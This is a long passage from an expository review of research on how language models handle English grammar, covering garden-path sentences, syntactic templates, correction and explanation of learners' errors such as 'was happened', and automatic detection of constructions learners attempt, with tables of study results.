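Yang and colleagues' test of question formation is larger and better controlled, with 500 sentence pairs for each of three types of relative clause. One pair contrasts "Will the man who did read the book leave?" with a wrong version that begins "Did the man who read". "Read" can stand without an auxiliary, so the wrong version has no sequence like "who crying" that would reveal the error. A system that guesses will get 50%.

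| System | Training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Table of five-word sequences | 10 million words | 60.7% |
| Table of five-word sequences | 100 million words | 57.5% |
| Small transformer | 10 million words | 55.7% |
| Small transformer | 100 million words | 51.9% |
| GPT-2 | 40 gigabytes | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not published | 96.8 to 99.8%, depending on the type |

Yang and colleagues had removed the rare helpful questions from the 10-million-word text, and they take the small transformer's 55.7% as a sign that it learned something about structure from indirect evidence. But the table of word sequences did better with the same text, so this score is not good evidence that the transformer learned structure. Children seem to need much less text than models. In a 1987 experiment, children aged about four and a half to six got 80% of such questions right.

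The results for larger models contradict the pattern view. GPT-5.4 had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, so its answers might have drawn on the many published discussions of this rule. GPT-2's score comes from the probabilities it gave the sentences, so repetition of those discussions is a less likely explanation. The partial view also needs adjusting, because GPT-5.4's answers followed the structure in a rare construction, possibly because questions and relative clauses are each common even though they are rarely combined in this way.

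### Sentences that invite the wrong parse

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. Then they reach "ran", which needs a subject, and have to reinterpret "the deer" as that subject. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the misreading.

Language models show signs of the same expectation. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that, for one type of garden path, GPT-2's surprisal at the point where the expected reading fails is about 4 bits higher than in an unambiguous version, which makes the words there about 16 times less probable. A table of three-word sequences could not produce such a difference in the sentence about the deer, because it would predict "ran" from "the deer" alone, with or without the comma. But human readers slow down much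 more than surprisal from the models tested predicts.

In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2026) directly tested how well people and 31 models understood seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. The models came from five families: OpenAI's models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, and versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each human participant read one sentence, at half a second per word, then had five seconds to answer a question about it. The models received the whole sentence at once, along with a few solved examples with other structures. Every sentence had a baseline version without the difficulty, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".

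The table gives the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI does not let users turn off GPT-5's reasoning, so the researchers ran it at low and high effort. The high-effort figures here are the low-effort scores plus the reported gains.

| Sentence | Misreading | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, baseline sentence | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | He hunted the deer | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
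| The policeman saw the lights were off. | He saw the lights | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Some houses are complex | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | The chef hired somebody | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Confusing who liked whom | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Head injuries need attention | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
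| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | The barber climbed it | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden-path structures and 93.7% on the other three. Even the nearby nouns that caused errors in the probes did not lower its accuracy on those three. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. They have not yet tested this explanation.

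The 46.8% score overstates how hard the garden path itself is. GPT-5 averaged only 64.5% on the baseline versions of the same four structures, so removing the garden path closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. In the deer example, GPT-5 did slightly better on the garden path than on the baseline. The problem there is the question, "Did the man hunt the deer?", because a man who is out hunting while a deer runs into the woods may well be hunting that deer. In an earlier study, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the same researchers concede that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", although they count "no" as correct.

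The expected answer to the garden-path questions is "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" will also score well on them. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.7% on the garden paths, well above GPT-5 at low effort, but only 33% on the sentences about head injuries, where the expected answer is "yes".

GPT-5's average on the garden paths rises to about 88.5% with high reasoning effort. Written reasoning often made the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models worse at garden paths. But a model that gains more than 40 points from extra reasoning must already have had most of the grammar it needed, but used little of it when answering quickly.

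Familiar wording and structure also point to different answers in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." "No suitcase is too small to be searched" means that even the smallest suitcase can be searched. By the same structure, the head injury sentence means that even the most trivial head injury can be ignored. Hardly anybody would want to say that, so people take it to mean that even trivial head injuries should not be ignored. On sentences like this, GPT-4o gave the literal reading only 32% of the time, much like people, while GPT-5 at low effort gave it 83% of the time.

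### What a human-like mistake shows

If a model answers that the man hunted the deer, it may have parsed "the deer" as the object of "hunted" and failed to revise that parse. Or it may associate men, hunting and deer without parsing the sentence. The earlier study found that people and models made fewer mistakes with "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", but either explanation predicts this.

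That study also had the models split each sentence in two, a task with no yes-or-no question. A correct answer would be "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models got over 90% of the baseline sentences right, and all did worse on the garden paths. So the order of the clauses affected their accuracy even when the words and the plausible story stayed the same. Still, "hunted the deer" is a familiar sequence that a model could copy without parsing it.

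Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, separated these explanations by testing how a garden path affects the next sentence. The experiments used 24 openly available models, 22 of them in the main comparison. Ding gave the models the sentence about the deer, followed by the opening "While the nurse washed", and compared the probability that "the baby" would come next as the object of "washed" with the probability that it would start a new clause. If a model still had the abandoned parse, it should now favour the object.

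A missing comma might have the same effect, since it suggests a writer who leaves commas out. So might the verb "hunted". To remove both influences, Ding also used sentences with "slept", which can't take "the deer" as its object, and versions of each sentence with a comma:

effect = (hunted − slept, without commas) − (hunted − slept, with commas)

Each term is the model's preference for an object after that sentence, measured as a difference in log probabilities. The effect was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, garden-path sentences raised the share of continuations with an object by about 5 percentage points.

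The passive provides the best control. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" also contains the words "hunted the deer", but the man is being hunted, so "the deer" cannot be the object. If the sequence of words caused the effect, the passive should have produced it too. It produced only 12% of the original effect in the typical model, but around half in some of the more capable models, so a misleading word sequence does have some effect of its own.

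Ding also replaced the models' internal states for "the deer" with states from another sentence. In the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the effect. A model computes those states before it reaches "ran" and cannot go back to revise them. Its states for later words, however, reflect the corrected parse. These models had therefore built a sentence structure that affected their output, contrary to the pattern view.

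A human-like mistake without such controls is weak evidence. People often overlook the missing verb in sentences like "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", but *The Missing-VP/NP Illusion Through the Lens of Language Models* (He and Frank) found no sign of this illusion in the surprisal of large pretrained models on English text. The illusion did appear in weaker systems, small networks of an older design. Amouyal and colleagues likewise found that the human pattern of lower scores on the difficult sentence than on its baseline tends to disappear in models too weak to understand either version or strong enough to understand both.

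### Templates that override meaning

Syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, are another surface cue that can conflict with a sentence's meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on templates by training them on a misleading link between templates and topics.

They took facts from Wikipedia, such as Paris being in France, and sorted them by topic, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a work's genre. Each topic had its own part-of-speech sequence. A prompt about countries might state that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply "France". The wording was vague so that it would not reveal the topic. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of openly available models, on the resulting 21,606 examples.

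They then tested the models with the topic's usual template and with a template from another topic. They also varied the words. Some prompts used synonyms or antonyms in the same template, some were paraphrases with a different template, and some put random words of the right classes into the usual template. Each cell below gives accuracy with the topic's own template, followed by accuracy with another topic's template, for the versions trained to follow instructions:

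| Words in the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |
| Random words | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |

When the template came from another topic but the question was still about the same pair, such as Paris and France, accuracy mostly fell by 0.4 to 0.5, whether the prompt used the training words, synonyms or antonyms. The drop was no smaller for larger models. In the usual template, antonyms barely reduced accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on what the prompt meant. The vague wording never changed the answer in training, so training did not teach the models to use its meaning.

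The models misused the templates, but they had to recognise them to do so. They treated a new sentence as the same kind of prompt when its words belonged to the same classes in the same order. A model that only stored word sequences would have had trouble with the synonyms. These models were therefore sensitive to an abstract pattern, although this sensitivity falls short of syntactic analysis.

The results for random words limit even this conclusion. Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", but nonsense prompts of this kind scored only 0.13 to 0.24 after fine-tuning. They are the only prompts that keep the word classes while removing all the related vocabulary. Synonyms and antonyms occur in much the same contexts as the words they replace, so the models may have relied on word order together with related vocabulary, not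 on word classes alone.

There is less evidence that ordinary training has the same result. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. When words were replaced with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 on familiar templates and 0.36 on unfamiliar ones. But the researchers did not know which templates were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. If the model fails with the original wording, it is likely to fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers did not test any reasoning models.

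The template experiment is the only one of the three that largely confirms the pattern view's prediction, and its training was designed to produce that result. The strong structural view fits the largest models' results on question formation, but it can't explain the lasting effect of abandoned parses or GPT-5's poor quick answers. The partial view fits best if we drop its claim that a construction's rarity decides whether a model follows structure. The amount of training text and the chance to reason before answering seem to matter at least as much.

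## Correcting learners' errors and explaining them

Suppose a learner writes "The accident was happened yesterday" and asks a chatbot to check it. The chatbot can correct the sentence to "The accident happened yesterday" and explain what was wrong. It could make this correction from frequency alone, because "accident happened" is common in English text and "was happened" is very rare. Explaining the error is harder, because the explanation must also hold for other sentences.

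### One error and three explanations

"Was happened" is wrong in any tense or context, because "happen" takes no object that could become the subject of a passive. Okamura and Shirahata (2024) explain "A letter was arrived" the same way in *Factors Causing Overpassivisation of Unaccusative Verbs by Japanese Learners of English*. A verb that takes an object can't always be made passive either, and Leong and Linzen studied exceptions such as "cost".

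Other explanations can sound just as good. A model might tell the learner that "was" is unnecessary because "happened" is already in the past tense, or that "yesterday" requires the simple past. Both lead to the right correction, but they mislead the learner about other sentences. "A letter was arrived" is ungrammatical and "The accident was reported yesterday" is fine, but a learner would judge them differently under each explanation:

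| Explanation of "was happened" | "A letter was arrived" | "The accident was reported yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| "Happen" takes no object, so it has no passive | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| "Happened" is already past, so "was" is unnecessary | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| "Yesterday" requires the simple past | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Only the first explanation is correct for both sentences. A learner who believed the second explanation might make a new error and write "The accident reported yesterday".

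A good explanation also has to address why the learner made the mistake. Okamura and Shirahata tested about 200 Japanese university students and found that, of three possible influences on errors like "was disappeared", the strongest was whether the subject was a living thing. They also describe an earlier study in which 98 students chose between forms like "disappeared" and "was disappeared". The students averaged 4.19 out of 5 when the subject was a person or animal, but only 2.47 when it was something like a ball or a letter. The students seem to have reasoned that a letter does nothing by itself, so the verb must be passive. They are right about the letter, so telling them that it "does the action" would only confuse them. They need to learn that a verb doesn't have to be passive just because its subject doesn't act.

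A correction without an explanation may not carry over to other verbs. The 38 Chinese undergraduates in *Why is this happened?* used and accepted wrong passives with every verb like *happen* in the study.

Linguists and teachers have written a lot about "was happened", so a model could repeat the right explanation from its training text. "Three weeks were elapsed before the reply came" contains the same error with a rarer verb, so it would be a better test of whether the model can work out the explanation.

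### How well models correct errors

Current models rarely fail on common errors. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested six models on 20 sentences based on the homework of biotechnical students learning English. Fifteen of the sentences contained a total of 39 grammatical errors. One of these sentences begins "The study was conduct by a team of researchers who has been working". The other five were grammatical but used everyday wording where a scientist would use a technical term, such as "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases".

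| Model | Grammatical errors corrected | Technical terms supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39 of 39 (100%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 of 39 (97%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 of 39 (97%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 39 (97%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 38 of 39 (97%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |

The difference between 97% and 100% is one error, and Šekrst and Kovačić consider the missed corrections defensible alternatives. But 39 errors are too few to establish that a model is nearly perfect. A model that failed on 7% of such errors would still correct all 39 about 6% of the time. The errors were also common ones, such as the wrong verb form in "was conduct by". None of the fifteen sentences puts a verb like "happen" in the passive.

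The terminology scores need even more caution because they come from only five sentences, all about the red pigment in tomatoes. GPT-5.2's total is 15 because it produced no answer for one sentence. In a second comparison, Šekrst and Kovačić counted 18 terms in the same five sentences, though they give the total as 19 in one place. GPT-4o supplied 4 of the 18 with the general prompt and 17 with a prompt that named the subject area, the topic and the scientific style. The differences in the totals are too small to explain this improvement.

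Šekrst and Kovačić attribute the improvement to naming the subject area, topic and style. But the second prompt also told GPT-4o to look for everyday language in place of technical terms, while the general prompt asked only for errors. "Heart and blood vessel diseases" is not an error in most kinds of writing, so GPT-4o may have been able to supply the technical term already, but not done so because the general prompt didn't ask for it.

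One of the fifteen sentences begins "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests". Some grammars make the verb agree with the nearer noun, "methodology", and others prefer the plural "suggest". Across twelve combinations of randomness settings, GPT-4o gave each form half the time and did not mention that grammars disagree. GPT-5.2 chose "suggests" and explained the nearer-noun rule. Claude Opus 4.6 considered both forms and explained the competing rules. A learner who got "suggest" from GPT-4o would probably conclude that "suggests" was a mistake.

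These answers came from a prompt that asked for explanations. When Šekrst and Kovačić gave ChatGPT the sentences without that request, as many students would, it corrected them but gave no reasons. They compare this to what language teachers call a recast, in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the error. In classroom research, pupils correct themselves less often after recasts than after other kinds of feedback. A student can ask ChatGPT for the reason, but first has to notice what changed.

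Šekrst and Kovačić do not report how often the models' explanations were correct, so the scores of 97 to 100% apply only to corrections.

### Changing sentences that were already correct

A score for corrected errors also leaves out the changes a model makes to sentences that were already correct. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) defines overcorrection as changing grammatical text to make it more fluent, or adding irrelevant output such as an introductory remark. If a learner writes "The accident happened near my house" and a model returns "The accident occurred close to my home", the learner may conclude that "happened" was wrong.

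Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured this in seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used collections of essays in which annotators had corrected the errors with as few changes as possible. Here, precision is the share of a model's changes that match the annotators', and recall the share of the annotators' changes that it makes. The usual overall score, F0.5, gives precision more weight, because a needless correction is worse for a learner than a missed one:

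F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

With a plain request to fix grammar and spelling, every model made many changes that the annotators had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro had these scores on the main test, where the approximate recall figures follow from the other two scores:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one sentence at a time | 53.3 | about 74 | 56.5 |
| Instructions to change as little as possible, a list of error types, and examples; 15 sentences at a time | 74.1 | 68.2 | 72.9 |
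| A refined version of those instructions; 15 sentences at a time | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 |

So with a plain request, nearly half of Gemini's changes did not match the annotators'. Some may have been good corrections that the annotators didn't choose. But precision rose by 21 points when the prompt asked for minimal changes, which suggests many of the others were optional. The last improvement is harder to interpret because Karpo and Chernodub refined the prompt on essays marked under the same scheme. They may have taught the models to follow the annotators' habits, for example with commas, as well as to make fewer unnecessary changes.

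In a separate comparison, telling models to make minimal changes also led them to miss more of the learners' real errors, lowering recall by 6 to 22 points depending on the model. Including examples of corrections recovered some of the loss for most models.

When Karpo and Chernodub increased the number of sentences in a prompt from 1 to 120, the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro left unchanged rose from 33.8% to 50.5%. They suggest that the model gives less attention to each sentence and corrects only the clearest errors, but they have not tested this. Whatever the cause, a learner who submits one sentence at a time is more likely to get a needless rewrite than one who submits a whole page.

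The majority-voting method is meant to reduce overcorrection by having one model correct the same text several times and keeping only the changes that most versions share. A model should correct "was happened" nearly every time, but its optional changes of wording will probably vary.

A system that simply made text more probable would overcorrect by rewriting sentences like "The moons emerge", which are unusual but grammatical. But instructions reduce overcorrection a good deal while keeping most of the right corrections, so the models can largely tell an error from an unusual choice of words when the prompt asks them to.

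### How often explanations are wrong

Research on explanations by large models began in earnest with Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a learner's sentence and its correction and asked for one explanation of each error. In a trial on 30 German sentence pairs, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 mentioned only 60.2% of the real changes, and only 67.5% of the changes it mentioned were real. For one short sentence, it stated that the word "Sie" had moved, although it had not, and gave no reason for the supposed move. (The published counts do not fit these percentages. GPT-4 mentioned 120 changes, and 67.5% of 120 is 81, which would be 90% of the 90 changes that the researchers found.)

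Much of the trouble came from finding the changes. When the researchers supplied a list of changes that they had made by hand, the two figures rose to 82.4% and 86.2%. They therefore split the task in two. A model first listed every word that the correction had inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, and GPT-4 then explained each item on the list. Two German teachers and one Chinese teacher checked the results:

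| Teachers' verdict | German (1,986 explanations) | Chinese (302 explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| Wrong description of the change | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Wrong reason for the change | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Wrong type of error | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Explanation of an error that was not there | 0.8% | 0% |

The teachers also noticed 67 German errors with no explanation, and none in Chinese. Both counts are too low, because GPT-4 skipped 96 of the 2,082 German changes on its list (4.6%) and 8 of the 310 Chinese ones.

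GPT-4 therefore rarely gave wrong reasons, the mistakes most likely to mislead a learner, once it had both the correction and a list of changes. But a true explanation can still be unhelpful. For the change from "mit 2 Zimmer" to "mit 2 Zimmern" ("with 2 rooms"), GPT-4 wrote only that the noun needs the dative case. It did not say that "mit" requires the dative, so the learner could not work out which case to use after "mit" next time. Telling a learner that "was happened" should be active is also true but leaves out the reason, which is that "happen" takes no object. A syntactic analysis provides what is missing in both cases, because it links the preposition to its noun and shows that the verb lacks an object.

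*EXCGEC* (2024) used a set of 8,216 Chinese examples and found that models trained to correct errors and explain them together did worse than a pipeline that handled the two tasks separately. *Evaluating large language models' Arabic grammar error corrections and explanations* reports that worked examples and further training improved both corrections and explanations.

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of two people who had taught English. GPT-4o wrote some comments in its own words, with or without a label for the type of error, and others by filling in stock templates. Four experienced teachers rated comments on 197 errors without knowing who or what had written them:

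| Source of the comment | Factually correct | Explains what is wrong and why | Gives a hint and not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 97.2% | 98.7% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, own words | 96.7 to 97.5% | 99.0 to 99.7% | 0 to 3% |
| GPT-4o, stock templates | 92.1% | 94.4% | 40% |

When GPT-4o explained errors in its own words, teachers rated its explanations as accurate as those written by people. But the researchers had already marked and corrected each error, so the comparison did not test the step at which GPT-4 had most often failed in 2023. The researchers also did not measure whether learners improved.

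The templates show how a plausible but wrong explanation can arise. GPT-4o was supposed to give no feedback if none of the templates for an error was suitable. It did so in only 37% of these cases, and otherwise filled in a template that did not fit.

GPT-4o also nearly always gave the correction itself, although the prompt encouraged hints and included examples. "Change 'eat' to 'ate'" is a direct correction, and "Change 'eat' to the past tense" is a hint. Coyne and colleagues cite research suggesting that direct corrections suit errors specific to one word, while hints work better for errors that break a general rule. "Was happened" breaks a general rule, so a teacher might ask the learner whether "happen" can have an object and let them correct the sentence.

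These high scores depend on raters agreeing about what makes an explanation correct, which is harder than agreeing about a correction. *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with the Arabic for "their friends came", in which a learner has written one letter of "friends" in the wrong form. The right form depends on a vowel, the vowel depends on the noun's case, and the noun has that case because it is the subject of "came". A comment about spelling alone would be accurate but omit two of the three steps.

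Elhady and colleagues replaced free comments with a fixed system of 374 types of explanation, so that a program could check a model's answers. The two people who designed the system used it to label 1,000 corrected words and agreed completely on only 78.7% of them. For syntactic errors, they agreed on the type of error 84.2% of the time but agreed on the precise explanation only 71.9% of the time.

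None of these percentages measures how well models explain "was happened". No study seems to have published a rate for explanations of wrong passives, and separate rates for tenses and verb forms are also hard to find. An average over all errors may hide a weakness, because it includes many capitalisation and spelling mistakes, which are easy to explain.

### Stating a rule and applying it

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses the term "inarticulate gap" for grammatical knowledge that a chat model has but fails to express in conversation. The opposite also occurs, when a model can state a rule but does not apply it when judging sentences.

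*Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical, because "only" at the front permits "ever". "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not, because "only" is inside the relative clause. Asked to reason step by step, Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, lost track of where "only" was, and chose the ungrammatical one. When the prompt included a written explanation of the rule, Sonnet chose correctly and referred to the position of "only".

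The researchers tested this on a larger scale. A strong model, either Sonnet or OpenAI's o1, first wrote an explanation of a rule for beginners, without example sentences. The researchers then put the explanation in a prompt and asked a model which sentence of a minimal pair was more acceptable. In English, they used BLiMP pairs that GPT-4o had found difficult. The table gives the percentage of right answers without a rule and with o1's explanation, when the models answered without reasoning in writing:

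| Area of grammar | GPT-4o, no rule | GPT-4o, rule | GPT-3.5, no rule | GPT-3.5, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers, such as "no" and "at least" | 81.0 | 99.3 | 59.7 | 95.0 |
| Words like "ever" | 73.3 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Displaced phrases and the gaps they leave | 75.3 | 94.4 | 52.7 | 88.9 |
| Places that a phrase cannot move out of | 77.2 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| Which subjects and objects a verb takes | 88.0 | 86.7 | 77.3 | 46.7 |
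| Average of all eight areas | 78.0 | 89.7 | 67.9 | 72.5 |

When GPT-4o was given the rule and also reasoned in writing, its average rose to 92.7%. Scheinberg and colleagues found similar benefits in Chinese and Russian.

The content of the rule mattered. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 90.2% with an explanation of the relevant rule and 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated one. When the prompt contained the explanations of all the rules together, like a small textbook, it scored 77.8%, no better than with no rule. So the model could fail to pick out or use the right rule even when it was in the prompt. This makes it less surprising that models don't always benefit from the grammar books in their training text.

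Sonnet's results provide the most direct evidence of a gap between stating and applying a rule, because it was tested with explanations it had written itself. These explanations raised its English average from 79.8% to 90.3%. However, the prompt for each explanation named the construction and included a few sentences marked good or bad. The explanations could therefore include information about what the test counts as correct, which Sonnet did not have when it judged the pairs without a rule.

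Large models did even better with examples than with a rule. With three solved pairs, Sonnet scored 97.3% in English, against 90.2% with a rule, and GPT-4o scored 94.5%, against 87.9%. For GPT-3.5 and the small Claude model Haiku, rules worked better than examples. The large models may have copied a surface pattern from the three pairs or inferred the rule from them, and we can't tell which from the scores.

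Rules helped most when they concerned a few particular words, and least when the model had to find the boundaries of a phrase or know which constructions a verb allows. "Was happened" is an error in the use of a verb. The study included only one set of 50 pairs from that area, so its figures are uncertain, but the drop in GPT-3.5's score from 77.3% to 46.7% is large. With Sonnet's explanation of the same construction, GPT-3.5 scored 79.3%. The wording of an explanation can therefore determine whether it helps or harms a model, just as it can for a learner.

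The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024. A newer model that reasons before it answers may recall the relevant rule by itself, in which case a written rule would add less. But if it recalls the wrong rule for "was happened", it may also apply that rule to the learner's next passive.

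## Identifying which constructions a learner has used

A correction concerns one sentence, but to follow a learner's progress, a teacher needs a record of which constructions the learner has tried and how often they used them correctly. A list of errors does not provide this, because a learner who wrote eight correct passives and one who wrote none would both have no errors in the passive.

The second learner may be avoiding the passive. *An Error in Error Analysis* (Schachter, 1974) compared how speakers of Persian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese learned English relative clauses. It argued that the Chinese and Japanese speakers avoided these clauses because they found them harder, and that counts of learners' errors had hidden this. *A second language classic reconsidered* (Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman, 1992) replied that Schachter's data neither prove nor disprove avoidance. Whatever the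 reason, if a learner doesn't use a construction, the teacher has no evidence that they can.

Even a correct sentence may not show what the learner knows. Šekrst and Kovačić cite the linguist Pit Corder, who warned in 1967 that learners may produce a correct form by imitation, without having learned the rule. A sentence written by a chatbot is no evidence of the learner's ability. Šekrst and Kovačić also cite an OECD report in which students who used general-purpose AI tools produced better work but did worse in later examinations.

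A system that tracks progress therefore has to identify the construction the learner attempted and judge whether the attempt succeeded. An overall complexity score isn't enough, because it doesn't show what to practise. *POLKE*, a paper about a rule-based program of the same name that finds grammatical constructions in text, makes a similar point about the limited use of such scores in teaching.

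### Comparing a sentence with its correction

*Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to do both. The English Grammar Profile is a list of over 1,000 statements about what learners can do, each at a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). One B1 statement covers affirmative passives in the past simple, such as "The documents were signed by the manager". Another covers "used to" for past habits and states that have ended.

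The Cambridge group's annotators look at the learner's sentence and a corrected version, and decide for each whether it uses the construction. The two answers together give the verdict. These are the group's examples for "used to":

| Learner's sentence | Corrected sentence | In the original? | In the correction? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music used to be my job. | Music used to be my job. | Yes | Yes | Successful attempt |
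| Music was use to be my job. | Music used to be my job. | No | Yes | Failed attempt |
| Music is used to evoke emotion. | Music is used to evoke emotion. | No | No | No attempt |
| I used to play music. | I usually play music. | Yes | No | Another kind of error |

In the third sentence, "is used" is a passive followed by a purpose, so "used" and "to" are next to each other only by coincidence. In the fourth, the learner formed "used to" correctly but meant something else. Neither sentence counts as an attempt in the scoring.

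Bannò and colleagues chose two yes-or-no questions because they expected annotators to disagree if asked directly what a learner had attempted. They also set some rules in advance. Misspellings don't matter, so "I am not good enagh" counts as a successful use of "enough" after an adjective. A sentence with both a right and a wrong use, as in "better or badder", counts as a failed attempt.

The method cannot label the error discussed earlier, "The accident was happened yesterday", as a "failed attempt" at the passive, because the corrected version, "The accident happened yesterday", contains no passive. Yet the learner's problem is that they use the passive with the wrong verbs. A system built on this method would need a separate check for constructions that the correction removes.

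### Rules and models on twelve constructions

To test the method, Bannò and colleagues took 3,671 sentence pairs from Write & Improve, a website where learners practise writing English. They chose 12 constructions from levels A1 to B2. For each construction, a filter picked out sentences likely to contain it, such as every sentence with the word "another", and an annotator labelled both sentences in the pair. In a pilot study, agreement between annotators was very high (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

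The group's hand-written rules combine word lists with the output of spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech and links words to their heads. The rule for "enough", for example, checks for an adjective just before it. The two language models, GPT-4.1 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, had to answer only yes or no. Their prompts included spaCy's tags for every word, partly because Cheng and Amiri had found models unreliable at fine-grained grammatical labelling. The tags had consistently improved the answers in preliminary experiments.

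The table gives average F1 scores over the 12 constructions. The automatic corrections came from GECToR, an older program that corrects a sentence by tagging each word with an edit.

| Attempts | Corrections | Rules | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Human | 72.4 | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| Successful | Automatic | 71.8 | 76.3 | 85.2 |
| Failed | Human | 56.6 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| Failed | Automatic | 28.8 | 47.3 | 51.7 |

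GPT-4.1's lead comes mainly from constructions that depend on meaning. The rule for "used to" accepts the phrase unless a form of "be" comes before it, so it would wrongly accept "a knife used to cut bread". The rule scored 70.6 on successful attempts, against 97.0 for GPT-4.1. The gap was wider for "would" when it refers to the future from a point in the past, as in "She said she would call". The rule requires "would", an infinitive and a past-tense verb, which also appear in "I liked it and would go again". The rule scored 26.2, against 81.8 for GPT-4.1.

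The rules did better than GPT-4.1 where a short list of words is enough to identify a construction. For irregular comparatives like "worse", they scored 81.0 on successful attempts and GPT-4.1 scored 72.1. But the rules still had trouble with failed attempts in sentences that also contained a successful one. The rule finds "better" in both "better or badder" and the corrected "better or worse", so it counts the attempt as successful. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 for the original and 1.0 for the correction, and that difference was enough to identify the failure.

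The scores for failed attempts are less reliable than the others because there were so few failed attempts. GPT-4.1 scored 100 on failed attempts at "used to", but there were only about six. The average gives three failed relative clauses the same weight as 56 failed passives. Bannò and colleagues also chose the probability threshold for a "yes" by finding which worked best on the same sentences they used to score the models. The scores are therefore an upper limit on what a school could expect from the models on new essays.

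### The past simple passive

On the past simple passive, the rules did slightly better than GPT-4.1 for both successful attempts (86.7 against 86.0) and failed ones (73.0 against 69.4). Qwen was further behind. The rule for this construction looks only for "was" or "were" with spaCy's tag for a passive auxiliary. Both models had that tag in their prompts but used it less consistently than the rule did.

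The comparison favours the rule, though. The filter that chose the test sentences required the word "was" or "were" and a passive auxiliary that spaCy had detected in the corrected version. If spaCy missed a passive, the sentence probably never entered the test, so the rule had little chance to fail on it. This also explains why the rule found 98.5% of all attempts, successful or not.

F1 also hides a difference that matters to learners. The published scores imply that the rule found 42 of the 56 failed passives and raised 17 false alarms, while GPT-4.1 found 34 and raised 8. GPT-4.1 is the better choice if a false alarm is worse than a missed error. Researchers use F0.5 for grammar correction because it penalises false alarms more heavily, and on that measure GPT-4.1 would score about 76 and the rule about 72.

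### When a program writes the corrections

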